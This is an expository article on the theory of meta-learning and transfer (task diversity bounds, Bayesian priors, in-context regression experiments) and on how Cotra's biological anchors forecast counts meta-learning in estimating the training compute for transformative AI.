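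In the example, suppose the 200 training tasks have 10,000 examples each, and one of the ten features matters in only one task. The squared error in the learned features is then about 0.1, even though there are still 2 million examples in total. A new task that depends entirely on the rare feature would have an error of that size, ten times the target. Tasks that don't use the rare feature would be fine, so the problem would be easy to miss in testing.

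Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea to features computed by deep networks and to other kinds of loss. They define diversity by comparing how much a wrong set of features hurts the training tasks on average with how much it could hurt the worst new task. If the training tasks are diverse, any harmful mistake in the features shows up during training. If the average harm can be as little as a tenth of the worst-case harm, an average loss of 0.001 in training may mean a loss of 0.01 on a new task. If no training task uses a feature, the training data cannot distinguish the right version of it from a wrong one, and a new task that needs it gains nothing.

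So the training tasks must differ enough to use all the features between them. But they must also be similar enough to need only a few features in total, because k determines both the cost of a new task and the cost of the source data. With d = 1,000 and the same target error, split equally as before, the numbers are:

| Features the tasks share (k) | Examples per new task | Source examples |
|---|---|---|
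| None learned (from scratch) | 100,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 100 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 500 | 100,000 | 100 million |

With 500 features, the learner uses 100 million source examples and still needs as many examples of each new task as it would learning from scratch. Splitting the error differently would help by at most a factor of two.

Meta-training one system on everything involves a tradeoff, because a wider range of tasks is more likely to cover whatever a new task needs, but the tasks probably have less in common. The bounds offer little help in deciding which effect is larger, because nobody knows k for, say, the tasks in an office job. They also assume that the tasks share their features exactly, and Cai and colleagues note that approximate sharing may add errors.

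### The task distribution as a prior

The bounds so far concern learners that reuse a fixed set of features. A hierarchical Bayesian view of the saving also covers networks that learn in their memory. Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* includes a second model of this kind, in which a learner is unsure about the right prior and uses many tasks to infer it.

As the coin example showed, a network gets the lowest loss on randomly generated datasets by matching the Bayesian prediction. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the corresponding argument for memory-based meta-learners such as RL². To do as well as possible on average, the network has to weight each possible task by its probability given the observations so far. A network trained to the optimum therefore behaves like a Bayesian whose prior is the task distribution. Its memory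 only has to keep what bears on the next decision. For a coin of unknown bias, the counts of heads and tails are enough.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using small prediction and bandit problems with known Bayesian solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions. They also worked similarly inside, since the researchers could translate the internal state of one system into a state of the other that approximately reproduced the first one's behaviour. This is good evidence for small problems, but training may stop short of the optimum on harder ones, as it did when RL² fell behind the Gittins index on a bandit problem with 50 levers.

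A prior can greatly reduce the number of attempts the robot cook needs to find the pans. Suppose a kitchen has 20 cupboards, and the pans are equally likely to be in any of them. Searching takes 10.5 attempts on average, and meta-training cannot improve on that. Now suppose the pans are in the cupboard beside the stove in 90% of kitchens, and in the remaining 10% they are equally likely to be in any of the other 19. A Bayesian robot looks beside the stove first. It needs one attempt in 90% of kitchens and an average of 11 in the others, which averages 2 attempts overall.

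The saving comes entirely from the difference between the two distributions. In a ship's galley where the pans are somewhere else, the same robot needs about 11 attempts, slightly more than a robot that searches at random. It could do much worse if meta-training had included only kitchens with pans beside the stove. A strict Bayesian with that prior would give every other location a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. A real network would still act in such a kitchen, but nothing in its training would have made its behaviour sensible.

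The Bayesian account also implies that no meta-learner can do better, averaged over the task distribution, than a Bayesian learner with the right prior. If the 1,000 weights in each linear task were independent of one another and of the weights in every other task, even a perfect meta-learner would need about as many examples as ordinary regression to reach a low error. The ten shared features provide a much narrower prior, which rules out nearly all combinations of weights before the learner sees any examples.

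### When a network memorises its training tasks

A network trains on a finite list of tasks but may need to learn others later. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on linear problems with eight hidden weights. A transformer received up to 16 noisy examples of a problem as input and had to predict the next answer without changing its own weights.

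The researchers drew a fixed list of problems, each with weights from a normal distribution, and used only those in training. A learner could then make predictions in two sensible ways. If it knows the list, it can compare the examples with every problem on it and favour those that fit. This is the Bayesian solution for the training tasks, but it works badly for a problem that isn't on the list. The learner could instead use ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights directly while keeping them small. This is the Bayesian solution if any weights from the normal distribution are possible, and it works just as well on new problems.

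When trained on a short list of problems, the transformers behaved like the first kind of learner and failed on new ones. At around 16,000 training problems, they began to behave like ridge regression and handled new problems about as well. The researchers call this point a task diversity threshold.

This complicates the Bayesian account, because even with 16,000 problems, the list is still the true task distribution and the optimal solution is still to use the list. The transformers succeeded on new problems because they had not reached that optimum. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) similarly notes that ordinary least squares, another standard way of fitting weights, is the best solution for an unlimited number of training tasks but not for a finite number. The Bayesian account predicts that a network trained perfectly on a finite list would learn nothing useful for tasks outside it.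 Limits on the network and its training therefore seem to help make meta-learning general.

Later work supports this reading. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and then specialise in their training tasks. More training can therefore make a network worse at learning new tasks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a simplified transformer mathematically and also found a transition between memorising tasks and learning in general. The number of tasks at which this transition happens grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The figure of 16,000 therefore applies only to one network and training procedure, and does not carry over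 to other kinds of task.

Still, 16,000 tasks is far more than the 20 that Du and colleagues require for ten features. The most likely explanation is that their method assumes from the start that every task is linear and that all tasks share the same features. A transformer must also learn the form of the tasks, and training on only a few tasks does little to push it toward a general rule.

*Transformers as Algorithms* reports experiments in which transfer worked with fairly few training tasks, and worked better the closer the new task was to them. According to the same paper, a network trained on a great variety of tasks may still fail on a new one simply because its prompt is longer than any in training.

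### Returns to more meta-training data

In the linear bound, extra source data reduces the error in the features but does not change how quickly the error falls with each example of the new task. That part is always k/n. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, argue that this fails to capture what happens with large pretrained models, which learn new tasks from fewer examples the more data they trained on. They prove a result in which the rate itself improves:

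excess error is at most proportional to (n / ln n)^(−β + g), where g shrinks in proportion to 1/(ln m)^γ

Here n is the number of examples of the new task, m is the number of examples from each training task, and β is the rate that the best possible features would allow. The term g is a penalty for learning the features from limited data. As m grows, g goes to zero and the error falls almost as fast as it would with the best features.

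Fukuchi and colleagues get this result by changing what the outer loop minimizes. MAML minimizes the error that remains after adapting to a task. Their method instead estimates how complex the final, task-specific part of the model has to be for each training task, and chooses the features that make the highest of these estimates as low as possible. A simpler final part needs fewer examples. More data per training task makes the complexity estimates more accurate, which leads to better features.

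The improvement is slow because it depends on the logarithm of m. Suppose β is 0.8 and γ and the constants are one. Reaching an excess error of 0.01 on a new task then takes about 10,400 examples if each training task has 1,000 examples, about 4,700 if each has 1 million, and about 2,500 if each has unlimited data. A thousandfold increase in meta-training data cuts the examples needed for a new task by a little more than half. These figures come from an upper bound, so real systems might improve faster.

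The theorem also needs enough training tasks to represent the whole task distribution, and a class of possible features that satisfies two technical conditions at once. Fukuchi and colleagues call finding a concrete example of such a class an important open problem, so the law does not yet apply to any particular network. They did test a simplified version of the idea by adding a complexity penalty to several existing meta-learning methods. The penalty consistently reduced the number of examples needed for new tasks.

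## How the biological anchors forecast counts meta-learning

Forecasters can't use learning theory to estimate how much compute it would take to train a system that quickly learns the tasks people do, because nobody knows how many features those tasks share. They have instead extrapolated from the training of existing networks. The most detailed attempt, Cotra's 2020 report, uses the human brain as a guide to how large a network would have to be, and treats meta-learning mainly as something that adds to the compute needed for training.

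The report estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that would, with many copies at work, speed up economic growth about tenfold. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The report considers six hypotheses about how much computation the training would take, each anchored to something in biology. One starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, for example, and another from that of all animal brains since the first neurons. Three of the hypotheses, with a combined probability of 65%, share a formula:

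training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

This is the same product as before, FLOP per second times seconds per trial times number of trials, with the number of trials estimated from the size of the model.

| Term | Meaning | Central value for a transformative model |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 10^16 |
| H | Effective horizon length: subjective seconds per data point | Anywhere from 1 to 10^9 |
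| P | Number of parameters (weights) | 3 × 10^14 |
| K and α | Constants that relate parameters to data | 1,700 and 0.8 |
| K × P^α | Number of data points | 6.5 × 10^14 |

Cotra bases F on the brain, which has up to 10^15 synapses, or connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Cotra counts roughly one FLOP per firing, which makes 10^15 FLOP per second. A transformative model might need only a tenth as much compute, because it could do without some human abilities. But human designs tend to be about a hundred times less efficient than their natural counterparts, so the central estimate is ten times the brain's figure. Cotra then derives P from F using a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, based on existing networks.

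K and α come from theory and from the amounts of data that earlier networks needed. With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points. Each data point also takes ten times as much computation to process, so training takes about 63 times as much computation.

### What counts as a data point

Cotra calls H, the effective horizon length, the biggest source of uncertainty. H is the average amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the full definition, which mentions things that can lengthen the horizon, such as sparse or noisy feedback, actions with delayed consequences, and rare but very important situations. The "time horizons" in the project's own forecasts instead measure the length of task, in human working time,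 that a model can complete.

In the AXRP interview, Cotra gave examples of data points of very different lengths. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so one word can be a data point. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won, and a student may spend an hour on a hard mathematics problem before looking up the answer. For evolution, a data point is an animal's whole life, because the feedback is whether the animal had offspring.

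A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If an image classifier got feedback on only half its answers, it would need more images, but a computer could still process them all in parallel. A robot that makes coffee has to walk to the kitchen, boil the coffee and pour it before it gets any feedback, even if that feedback is perfectly accurate. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would be as short, because horizons were already growing. In 2015, programs that played Atari games were trained with a horizon of roughly 7 seconds. By 2020, programs that played Dota and StarCraft had horizons of 5 to 10 minutes.

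Meta-learning lengthens the horizon because each evaluation of the learner requires a whole learning run. The robot cook's outer loop got one data point every 10,000 subjective seconds, while ordinary training got one every 100. If the network size and number of data points stay the same, meta-training therefore takes a hundred times as much computation.

### Three ranges and their costs

Cotra splits the possible horizons into three ranges. The dollar figures below use the report's price for 2020, 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

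| Range | Horizon length | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Cost at 2020 prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | $100 trillion | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | $300,000 trillion | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | $1 billion trillion | 15% |

The report's text gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, but a median of one year fits only a lower end of 1.7 weeks, the figure in a visual summary by the research group Epoch AI.

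These medians are rough. Epoch AI gives them as 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, while multiplying the central values in the formula gives about 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38. Cotra worked with probability distributions rather than single values. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, described the estimates as still "very much in flux". But in all of these versions, training takes at least 100,000 times as much compute in the long range as in the short one.

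*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) relies heavily on Cotra's data but separately estimates how much compute the largest training runs of the next few decades might use. Its estimate is 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP for budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion. Cotra's short-horizon median is in the middle of that range, the medium-horizon median is slightly above it, and the long-horizon median is 10,000 times beyond the top. The paper also treats meta-learning as one of the most compute-intensive kinds of training, because feedback is so infrequent that a given amount of computation produces only a fairly small model.

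The difference is smaller when measured in years. According to Epoch AI's summary, the forecast assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025. Together these trends multiply the effective compute a developer can afford (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 2.5 a year. A horizon a thousand times as long would delay a transformative model by roughly eight years, or by twelve once spending reaches its assumed ceiling of 1% of the largest economy. The trends in algorithms and prices also level off eventually, so the delay could be longer. The report's central date was 2050, which Cotra moved to 2040 in 2022. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported that effective compute had grown faster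 than Cotra assumed. A long horizon would therefore have caused a shorter delay than the original forecast implied.

### Why a fast learner might need year-long data points

For Cotra, meta-learning is the likeliest reason that training a transformative model would require long horizons. The argument can be put as five steps:

1. A transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a human.
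2. Learning algorithms written by people, such as stochastic gradient descent, are much less efficient than that, and they aren't improving fast enough to catch up soon.
3. So the efficient learning process must itself come out of training, which means meta-learning.
4. Evolution selected animals for fast learning over many generations, each of which lasted months or years.
5. So it may take about that long to tell which of two similar models learns better. Each data point of meta-training would then last months or years, and meta-training would be very expensive.

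The forecast requires human-like learning because a transformative model must have such a large effect. A transformative model trained in 2020 would have had to double the economy by about 2024. Cotra sees two main ways a model could do that. It could take over a large share of jobs, which would require picking up new skills at work much as a person does. Or it could speed up research far more than tenfold, which would require mastering complicated fields with little help, since human researchers couldn't keep up with it. In both cases it would face problems that its training data did not fully cover.

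Slow learners could still be very useful. Cotra thought networks trained on short-horizon tasks could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and some routine programming. The argument also concerns a single model that transforms the economy on its own. In the AXRP interview, Cotra allowed that many specialised models might together have the same effect sooner. If so, none would need to learn arbitrary new skills, but somebody would still have to train each one for its job.

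Gradient descent makes the same kind of small adjustment after every data point, while a person can reason about what a piece of evidence means and which beliefs it should change. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without dramatically improving its sample efficiency, so Cotra thought it relatively unlikely that they would soon design anything close to human learning by hand. This extrapolation is reasonable, but a single good idea could prove it wrong.

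The conclusion that fast learning must come from meta-learning also assumes that ordinary training won't produce it as a by-product. In 2020, GPT-3 could already learn some tasks from examples in its input. Cotra knew this but gave it little weight, because a person could have done most of those tasks from the description alone, in less than a minute each. Learning an unfamiliar video game seemed a better test, and no model had passed it.

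Animals can learn to do things their ancestors never had to do. Mice and crows can learn tricks, and dogs can spend months learning to guide blind people or find drugs. Cotra takes this as a sign that evolution shaped much of the brain for learning, including its attention, motivation and childhood development.

The step from there to the length of a data point is the least rigorous part of the argument. Natural selection took a generation to produce each result, but a test designed to measure learning might not take as long. Cotra calls the generation-length figure a "naive" default and gives several reasons why the true horizon may be much shorter. Even the default does not imply that training would take as much computation as evolution did. A separate hypothesis covers that possibility. It assumes that all the nervous systems alive at any one time performed about 10^25 FLOP per second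 for 10^16 seconds, which comes to 10^41 FLOP, a thousand times the long-horizon median. The long-horizon hypothesis takes only the length of a data point from evolution, and assumes that gradient descent would make much better use of each one.

Meta-learning could also account for most of the training computation while making up only a small part of training. Suppose 99% of data points last one second and the remaining 1% last a year. The average horizon is then about 316,000 seconds, or 3.7 days, almost entirely because of the year-long data points. Cotra was initially sympathetic to the view that a small share of long-horizon training would determine the total, but became very uncertain. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating the computation for each phase of training separately. A language model's pretraining, for example, has a horizon of one token, while later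 training on human feedback arguably has a longer one.

The long-horizon (15%), genome (10%) and evolution (10%) hypotheses all assume meta-learning or something similar, and together they make up 35% of the forecast's probability. The medium-horizon hypothesis, the most likely at 30%, depends on meta-learning indirectly, because Cotra thinks that if the naive horizon for meta-learning is several months, various shortcuts could plausibly bring it down to hours or days.

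### Meta-learning as a saving

Karnofsky's August 2021 summary of the report uses meta-learning in the opposite way. It describes the forecast as an estimate of when it will become affordable to train a model on the hardest human tasks by fairly crude trial and error. Karnofsky then lists reasons this estimate could be too conservative, meaning that transformative AI might arrive sooner. One is that researchers might find far more efficient training methods, such as meta-learning. To Karnofsky's knowledge, meta-learning had not yet had great success.

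So meta-learning raises Cotra's estimate, while Karnofsky sees it as a reason to think the estimate is too high. These views conflict less than they seem to, because making a fast learner and teaching it a new task require separate amounts of compute. Most of Cotra's long-horizon estimate is the compute needed to make the learner. Fast learning saves compute afterwards, each time the finished model picks up a new skill.

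For a transformative model, the gap between these costs would be enormous. Suppose the trained model takes one subjective year to learn a new job. At 10^16 FLOP per second, that is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or $3 million at 2020 prices, and every copy of the model could then use the skill. This is far less than the 10^38 FLOP spent on training the model in the first place, but it doesn't bring forward the date when somebody can afford that training.

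It would therefore be a mistake to reduce Cotra's long-horizon figure of 10^38 FLOP on the grounds that the model will learn quickly, because that figure already includes the compute needed to train it to do so. The label "trial and error" makes this easy to miss, since it suggests that the model learns each hard task separately, whereas the long-horizon hypothesis already assumes that it learns how to learn.

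Karnofsky's point still holds if meta-learning reduces the compute that the outer loop needs. The constants K and α describe how much data gradient descent needs. A learned update rule, like the small optimiser network that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained, might get the same result from fewer data points. If it needed a tenth as many, K and the total training compute would both fall to a tenth, whatever the horizon. Training the update rule would also take compute, but developers might be able to train it on small networks and then use it on a large one. In the formula, meta-learning raises the total when it lengthens H and lowers it when it reduces K or α, and it could do both in the same project.

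### The price of learning video games

Cotra's $200 million model that learns video games as quickly as a person is small enough to show both costs. H is one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, F is 10^11 and P is 3 × 10^9. The formula gives

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this costs about $230 million. The report rounds the totals to 2 × 10^25 FLOP and $200 million. Its printed calculation uses 10^11, the value of F, in place of the number of parameters. That would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP and almost $4 billion, so the printed answer evidently assumes 3 × 10^9 parameters. This smaller number also fits the ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second used elsewhere in the forecast.

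The last two factors multiply to 65 billion data points, each an hour of play. This is about 7.4 million years of play, or 18 times AlphaStar's 400,000 years.

For comparison, suppose a network of the same size learns a single game by ordinary training, with useful feedback every second. (The one-second horizon is invented.) This network needs the same number of data points, but each is 1/3,600 as long.

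| | Making the learner | Learning each new game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, $65,000 |
| Meta-learning | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, $230 million | 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP, 0.4 cents |

In the right-hand column, meta-learning makes training millions of times cheaper, but in the left-hand column it adds a very large cost where there was none. If the learner spends one data point's worth of experience on each new game, the cost of making the learner is the cost of one learning run multiplied by the number of data points, here 65 billion.

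Cotra used this example to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. It may work well only with larger networks and longer horizons than anyone had paid for. The example's $200 million cost makes this plausible, since *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts the cost of the largest publicly documented runs at that time, including those for GPT-3 and AlphaStar, in the low millions of dollars. But meta-learning would have achieved just as little by 2020 if it did not work at any size. The example shows that this poor record is consistent with meta-learning working at larger scale, but gives little evidence that it does.

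### A learner the size of a genome

The genome hypothesis describes a way to make a fast learner with less compute. Evolution searched over genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain and are much smaller than a list of settings for every synapse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so the hypothesis sets P at 7.5 × 10^8. It keeps F at 10^16 and the horizon long, at between 1 and 32 years. In the AXRP interview, Cotra placed it halfway between already having a baby's learning algorithm and repeating all of evolution's work to find one.

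The median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, compared with 10^38 for the long-horizon hypothesis. Nearly all of the reduction comes from having 400,000 times fewer parameters, which by the 0.8 rule need about 30,000 times fewer data points.

Cotra distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the first, researchers could soon build a network with this few parameters. It would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, where ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. Cotra doubts this version because such a design would have saved a lot of computation on other tasks, so researchers would probably already be using it. It is also unclear whether gradient descent could search the space of such networks effectively. The second version keeps an ordinary large network and uses the genome only to estimate how many of its data points need a long horizon. Cotra finds this more plausible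 but is somewhat sceptical of both.

The main evidence against them is another calculation with video games. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size, so a mouse-like learner would also need 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. With one hour-long data point per parameter, meta-training takes

10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

This costs $2.7 million, although the report gives the figure as $2.25 million. Several companies could have paid that in 2020. Researchers had tried various forms of meta-learning, yet no model could learn a complex new game in several minutes of play. Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the genome hypothesis, whereas the same lack of results had been only weak evidence when the cost was $200 million.

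However, this calculation uses fewer parameters than the earlier one and replaces the usual rule for data with one data point per parameter.

| Parameters | Rule for data points | Data points | Training FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^9 | 1,700 × P^0.8 | 6.5 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^25 | $230 million |
| 7.5 × 10^8 | 1,700 × P^0.8 | 2.1 × 10^10 | 7.7 × 10^24 | $77 million |
| 7.5 × 10^8 | One per parameter | 7.5 × 10^8 | 2.7 × 10^23 | $2.7 million |

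Using a genome's worth of parameters makes meta-training only three times cheaper, because the video-game network was already small. The new data rule makes it another 28 times cheaper. But Cotra says that the genome hypothesis uses the same scaling behaviour as the others, and on that basis meta-training would cost $77 million. Probably nobody would have spent that much in 2020 on a model that was good at learning new video games, so the absence of such a model is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the report suggests.

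In the AXRP interview, Cotra gave another reason for the low weight, one that does not depend on the price of the video-game model. The hypothesis seemed to require two-step meta-learning, in which training finds a compact recipe and the recipe produces the learner. Few researchers worked that way, and related attempts, such as automated searches for better network designs, did not seem to have worked very well.

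## Two disputes about the forecast

Cotra's argument that meta-training will be very expensive could be wrong in two ways. Developers might train a fast learner without learning runs that last months or years, which would make it much cheaper. Or a transformative model might not need to learn quickly, so nobody would have to pay for a fast learner before AI transforms the economy. Cotra listed reasons for doubt on the first point in 2020 and had largely changed position on the second by 2022.

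### Shortcuts around long learning runs

In Cotra's most detailed picture of a long-horizon training run, AI agents compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. The competition is supposed to favour general intelligence, as it may have done in human evolution. A model could also work alone, spending subjective years on a theorem or a novel and getting feedback only at the end. In both cases, models would probably have to take thousands of steps per second for training to finish in a reasonable time, so people could interact with them during only a tiny part of it.

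One of several possible ways for developers to avoid this is to have people judge a model's actions before the consequences arrive. Adults praise a child for brushing their teeth long before the benefit comes, and human raters can likewise approve of a model's individual steps. Predicting what raters will approve of may take a much smaller network than acting well does. If so, a modest number of human judgements could train a small rating model, which could then score a large model's attempts as often as necessary. This approach seems less promising for teaching a model to learn than for teaching most other skills, because raters would have to recognise good learning from a few steps.

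Long decisions can also consist of short steps. Someone who sells a company can usually explain why. For example, the company had no obvious way to find new users, so it wasn't worth more than the offer, which made the offer a good one. Developers could train a model on steps like these, chain many of them together, and then train the model to give the chain's final answer directly. Cotra compares this to the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which searched through many possible moves and trained its network to imitate the result.

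Some skills learned on short problems may extend to longer ones. A model that practises arithmetic on numbers of increasing length might learn the underlying rules and then handle numbers far longer than any in training. In some tasks, the model only has to act at the beginning, and a program can then simulate the consequences. Cotra expects the simulation to take much less computation than running the model.

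Cotra thought these methods would take years to develop and were more likely to shorten horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### How many trials have to be long

A skill that takes a long time to test may still be simple to learn. Cotra's example is a simulated body that earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to control the body is complicated, but feedback on each movement comes quickly. Choosing a direction takes 10,000 steps to test, but there are only two to choose from. If N trials last one step and M trials last 10,000, the average horizon is

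(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

Suppose each step takes a second, and there are a million one-second trials and 100 trials of 10,000 seconds each. The average trial then lasts about 2 seconds. The long trials use half the computation, so including them only doubles the total.

The result is very different if long trials make up a fixed percentage of the total, as in the earlier example, where 1% of trials last a year and the average exceeds three days. Year-long trials account for half of the computation once they make up one in 32 million trials.

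Cotra also considers a mixture in which some fraction q of the data goes to one-second trials, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second trials, and so on up to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. This mixture represents short skills that partly transfer to longer ones. The average trial length depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured.

| Mixture of trials | Average horizon |
|---|---|
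| 1 million of 1 second, 100 of 10,000 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Ten timescales, q = 80% | 15 minutes |
| 99% of 1 second, 1% of 1 year | 3.7 days |
| Ten timescales, q = 20% | 4.4 years |

One way to guess the number of long trials is to use the size of the human genome. By the forecast's usual rule, a genome's worth of parameters needs about 2 × 10^10 data points. If each of these lasted a year, and all the other data points of a transformative model lasted a second, the average horizon would be about 17 minutes, on the boundary between Cotra's short and medium ranges. So even if a fast learner needs year-long runs, the long-horizon estimate could be far too high.

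OpenAI Five provides some evidence that a model can manage with few long trials. Games of Dota last about 20 minutes, but it learned to play with a horizon of about two minutes. It was excellent at fast combat and mediocre at overall strategy, and still beat human players. Cotra suggests that strategy may have taken up fewer of its parameters, but admits that it is hard to say what share of a network belongs to any one skill. The comparison also favours short horizons, because quick reflexes can make up for poor strategy in Dota, whereas in meta-learning the developer wants the long-horizon skill itself.

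### An experiment with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of the forecast's formula directly. They trained networks of different sizes on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and an artificial task with handwritten digits. Game scores rise unevenly during training, so they measured performance by the least computation any network of the same family would need to reach a given score. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with network size and the amount of experience, following a power law like the one for language models.

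Hilton and colleagues used a task with digits to change the horizon while keeping everything else the same. At each step, the network receives a random digit and immediately gets a point if it names the digit correctly. They made the training algorithm give each answer credit for later rewards too, over a horizon of h steps, with h from 1 to 256. The later rewards don't depend on the answer, so they only add noise.

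In theory, the noise has one part that comes from the task and another that grows roughly in proportion to h. Training can make up for it by averaging over proportionally more data, which gives

steps needed = a + b × h

where a and b depend on the network and the target performance. The number of steps needed for 99% accuracy followed this formula closely, though less so for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, increasing h even reduced the number of steps, which Hilton and colleagues think may be due to poorly chosen training settings.

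In Cotra's formula, the experience needed is proportional to the horizon. To see the difference, suppose that a is 1 million and b is 10,000 (both invented). A horizon of 1 requires 1.01 million steps, a horizon of 100 requires 2 million, and a horizon of 10,000 requires 101 million. The first hundredfold increase in the horizon only doubles the experience needed, while the second multiplies it by about 50. Under Cotra's formula, each increase would multiply it by 100. The formula may therefore overstate the experience needed for moderately long horizons, although it becomes nearly right for very long ones. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether a is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

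However, the experiment leaves out several things that could make training over long horizons take more compute. The networks received a reward at every step, never had to explore, and saw digits that did not depend on their earlier answers. Cotra's effective horizon length also covers sparse and noisy feedback. A robot cook that receives a single score after 10,000 seconds has a harder problem than a digit reader that gets a score at every step, even with irrelevant scores mixed in. None of the networks learned to learn, so the experiment is evidence about assigning credit over time, which is only one part of what makes meta-training slow.

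The video game results support the forecast's more general assumption that different tasks can need vastly different amounts of data. To use computation most efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1. Hilton and colleagues consider differences in horizon a plausible explanation for this gap.

Hilton and colleagues also found that the best network size grew as a power of the available computation, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8. In Cotra's formula, these values correspond to an α of 1.5 and 0.25, while Cotra used 0.8. This uncertainty could matter as much as the horizon. Increasing the number of parameters from 10^9 to 3 × 10^14 multiplies the data needed by about 23 if α is 0.25, by 24,000 if it is 0.8, and by 160 million if it is 1.5. They warn against taking their exponents literally, and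 suggest that careful measurements might give 0.5 for every kind of task, which would make α equal to 1.

More recent work has made such extrapolations somewhat more credible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used small experiments in two game environments to predict the performance and best settings of training runs with up to 100 times as much computation. But even Cotra's short-horizon median is about 100 million times the computation used to train GPT-3.

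### An expense that developers can decline

Jacob Cannell, who has written several posts comparing brains with neural networks, rejects the idea of long horizons for three reasons. First, if horizon length had a large effect on training, that effect should already appear in research on scaling. Second, sparse rewards are not a fundamental obstacle, since brains and networks can also learn by predicting their own input, which provides constant feedback. Third, meta-learning can only speed up progress, because developers won't use it if it makes training more expensive.

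The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Hilton and colleagues found an effect of horizon length, though only in an artificial task. The second resembles one of the views Cotra describes, in which a model learns such useful concepts from prediction that it needs very little training on anything else.

The third is correct whenever another method can produce an equally useful system. A developer who wants a model to play one video game will train it on that game, so the high cost of training a general game learner doesn't matter. But Cotra's argument assumes that no other method will work. If a transformative model has to learn new skills as quickly as a person, and gradient descent cannot do this, then a developer can't get such a model without paying for meta-learning.

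Cannell also suggests that large networks may learn to meta-learn internally, without being trained to. This is a better objection, because here he accepts that fast learning is necessary and denies only that it adds a separate training cost. If networks don't learn this on their own, the argument about cost depends on whether a transformative model has to learn quickly.

### Automating AI research first

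When Cotra revised the forecast in 2022, meta-learning that needed little compute had still not appeared. Cotra continued to give little weight to language models that learn from examples in their input. Cotra also dismissed another candidate, EfficientZero, a program that learned each game from a couple of hours of experience. It spent those hours learning things like which way the paddle moves, which a person can see in 15 to 60 seconds.

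Even so, Cotra more than doubled the probability of transformative AI by 2036, from 15% to 35%. One of the main reasons was that Cotra now required less of a model to count it as transformative. In 2020, Cotra had imagined a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially in science. By 2022, automating most of AI research seemed sufficient. If human researchers would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, they would need only one year once they had AI systems that made AI research progress ten times as fast.

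AI research may also be unusually easy to automate without a fast learner. Developers can train models on all public code, their own companies' code, and potentially recordings of engineers at work, and they can use smaller models to generate more practice material. Most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that produced it. A model could therefore be very useful even if its work stayed close to what it saw in training. Cotra still expected AI systems to become fast learners eventually, through meta-learning or better hand-written algorithms, but only after slower learners had greatly sped up research.

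This delays the need for meta-learning without reducing the computation it takes. Researchers would need a fast learner only after AI research has sped up, when they have AI systems to help them find a more efficient method. The first transformative model can be smaller and have a shorter horizon. Cotra also gave significant weight to the possibility that training it would take about as much computation as training a brain-sized language model, with a horizon of about one second instead of the short range's median of 32 seconds.

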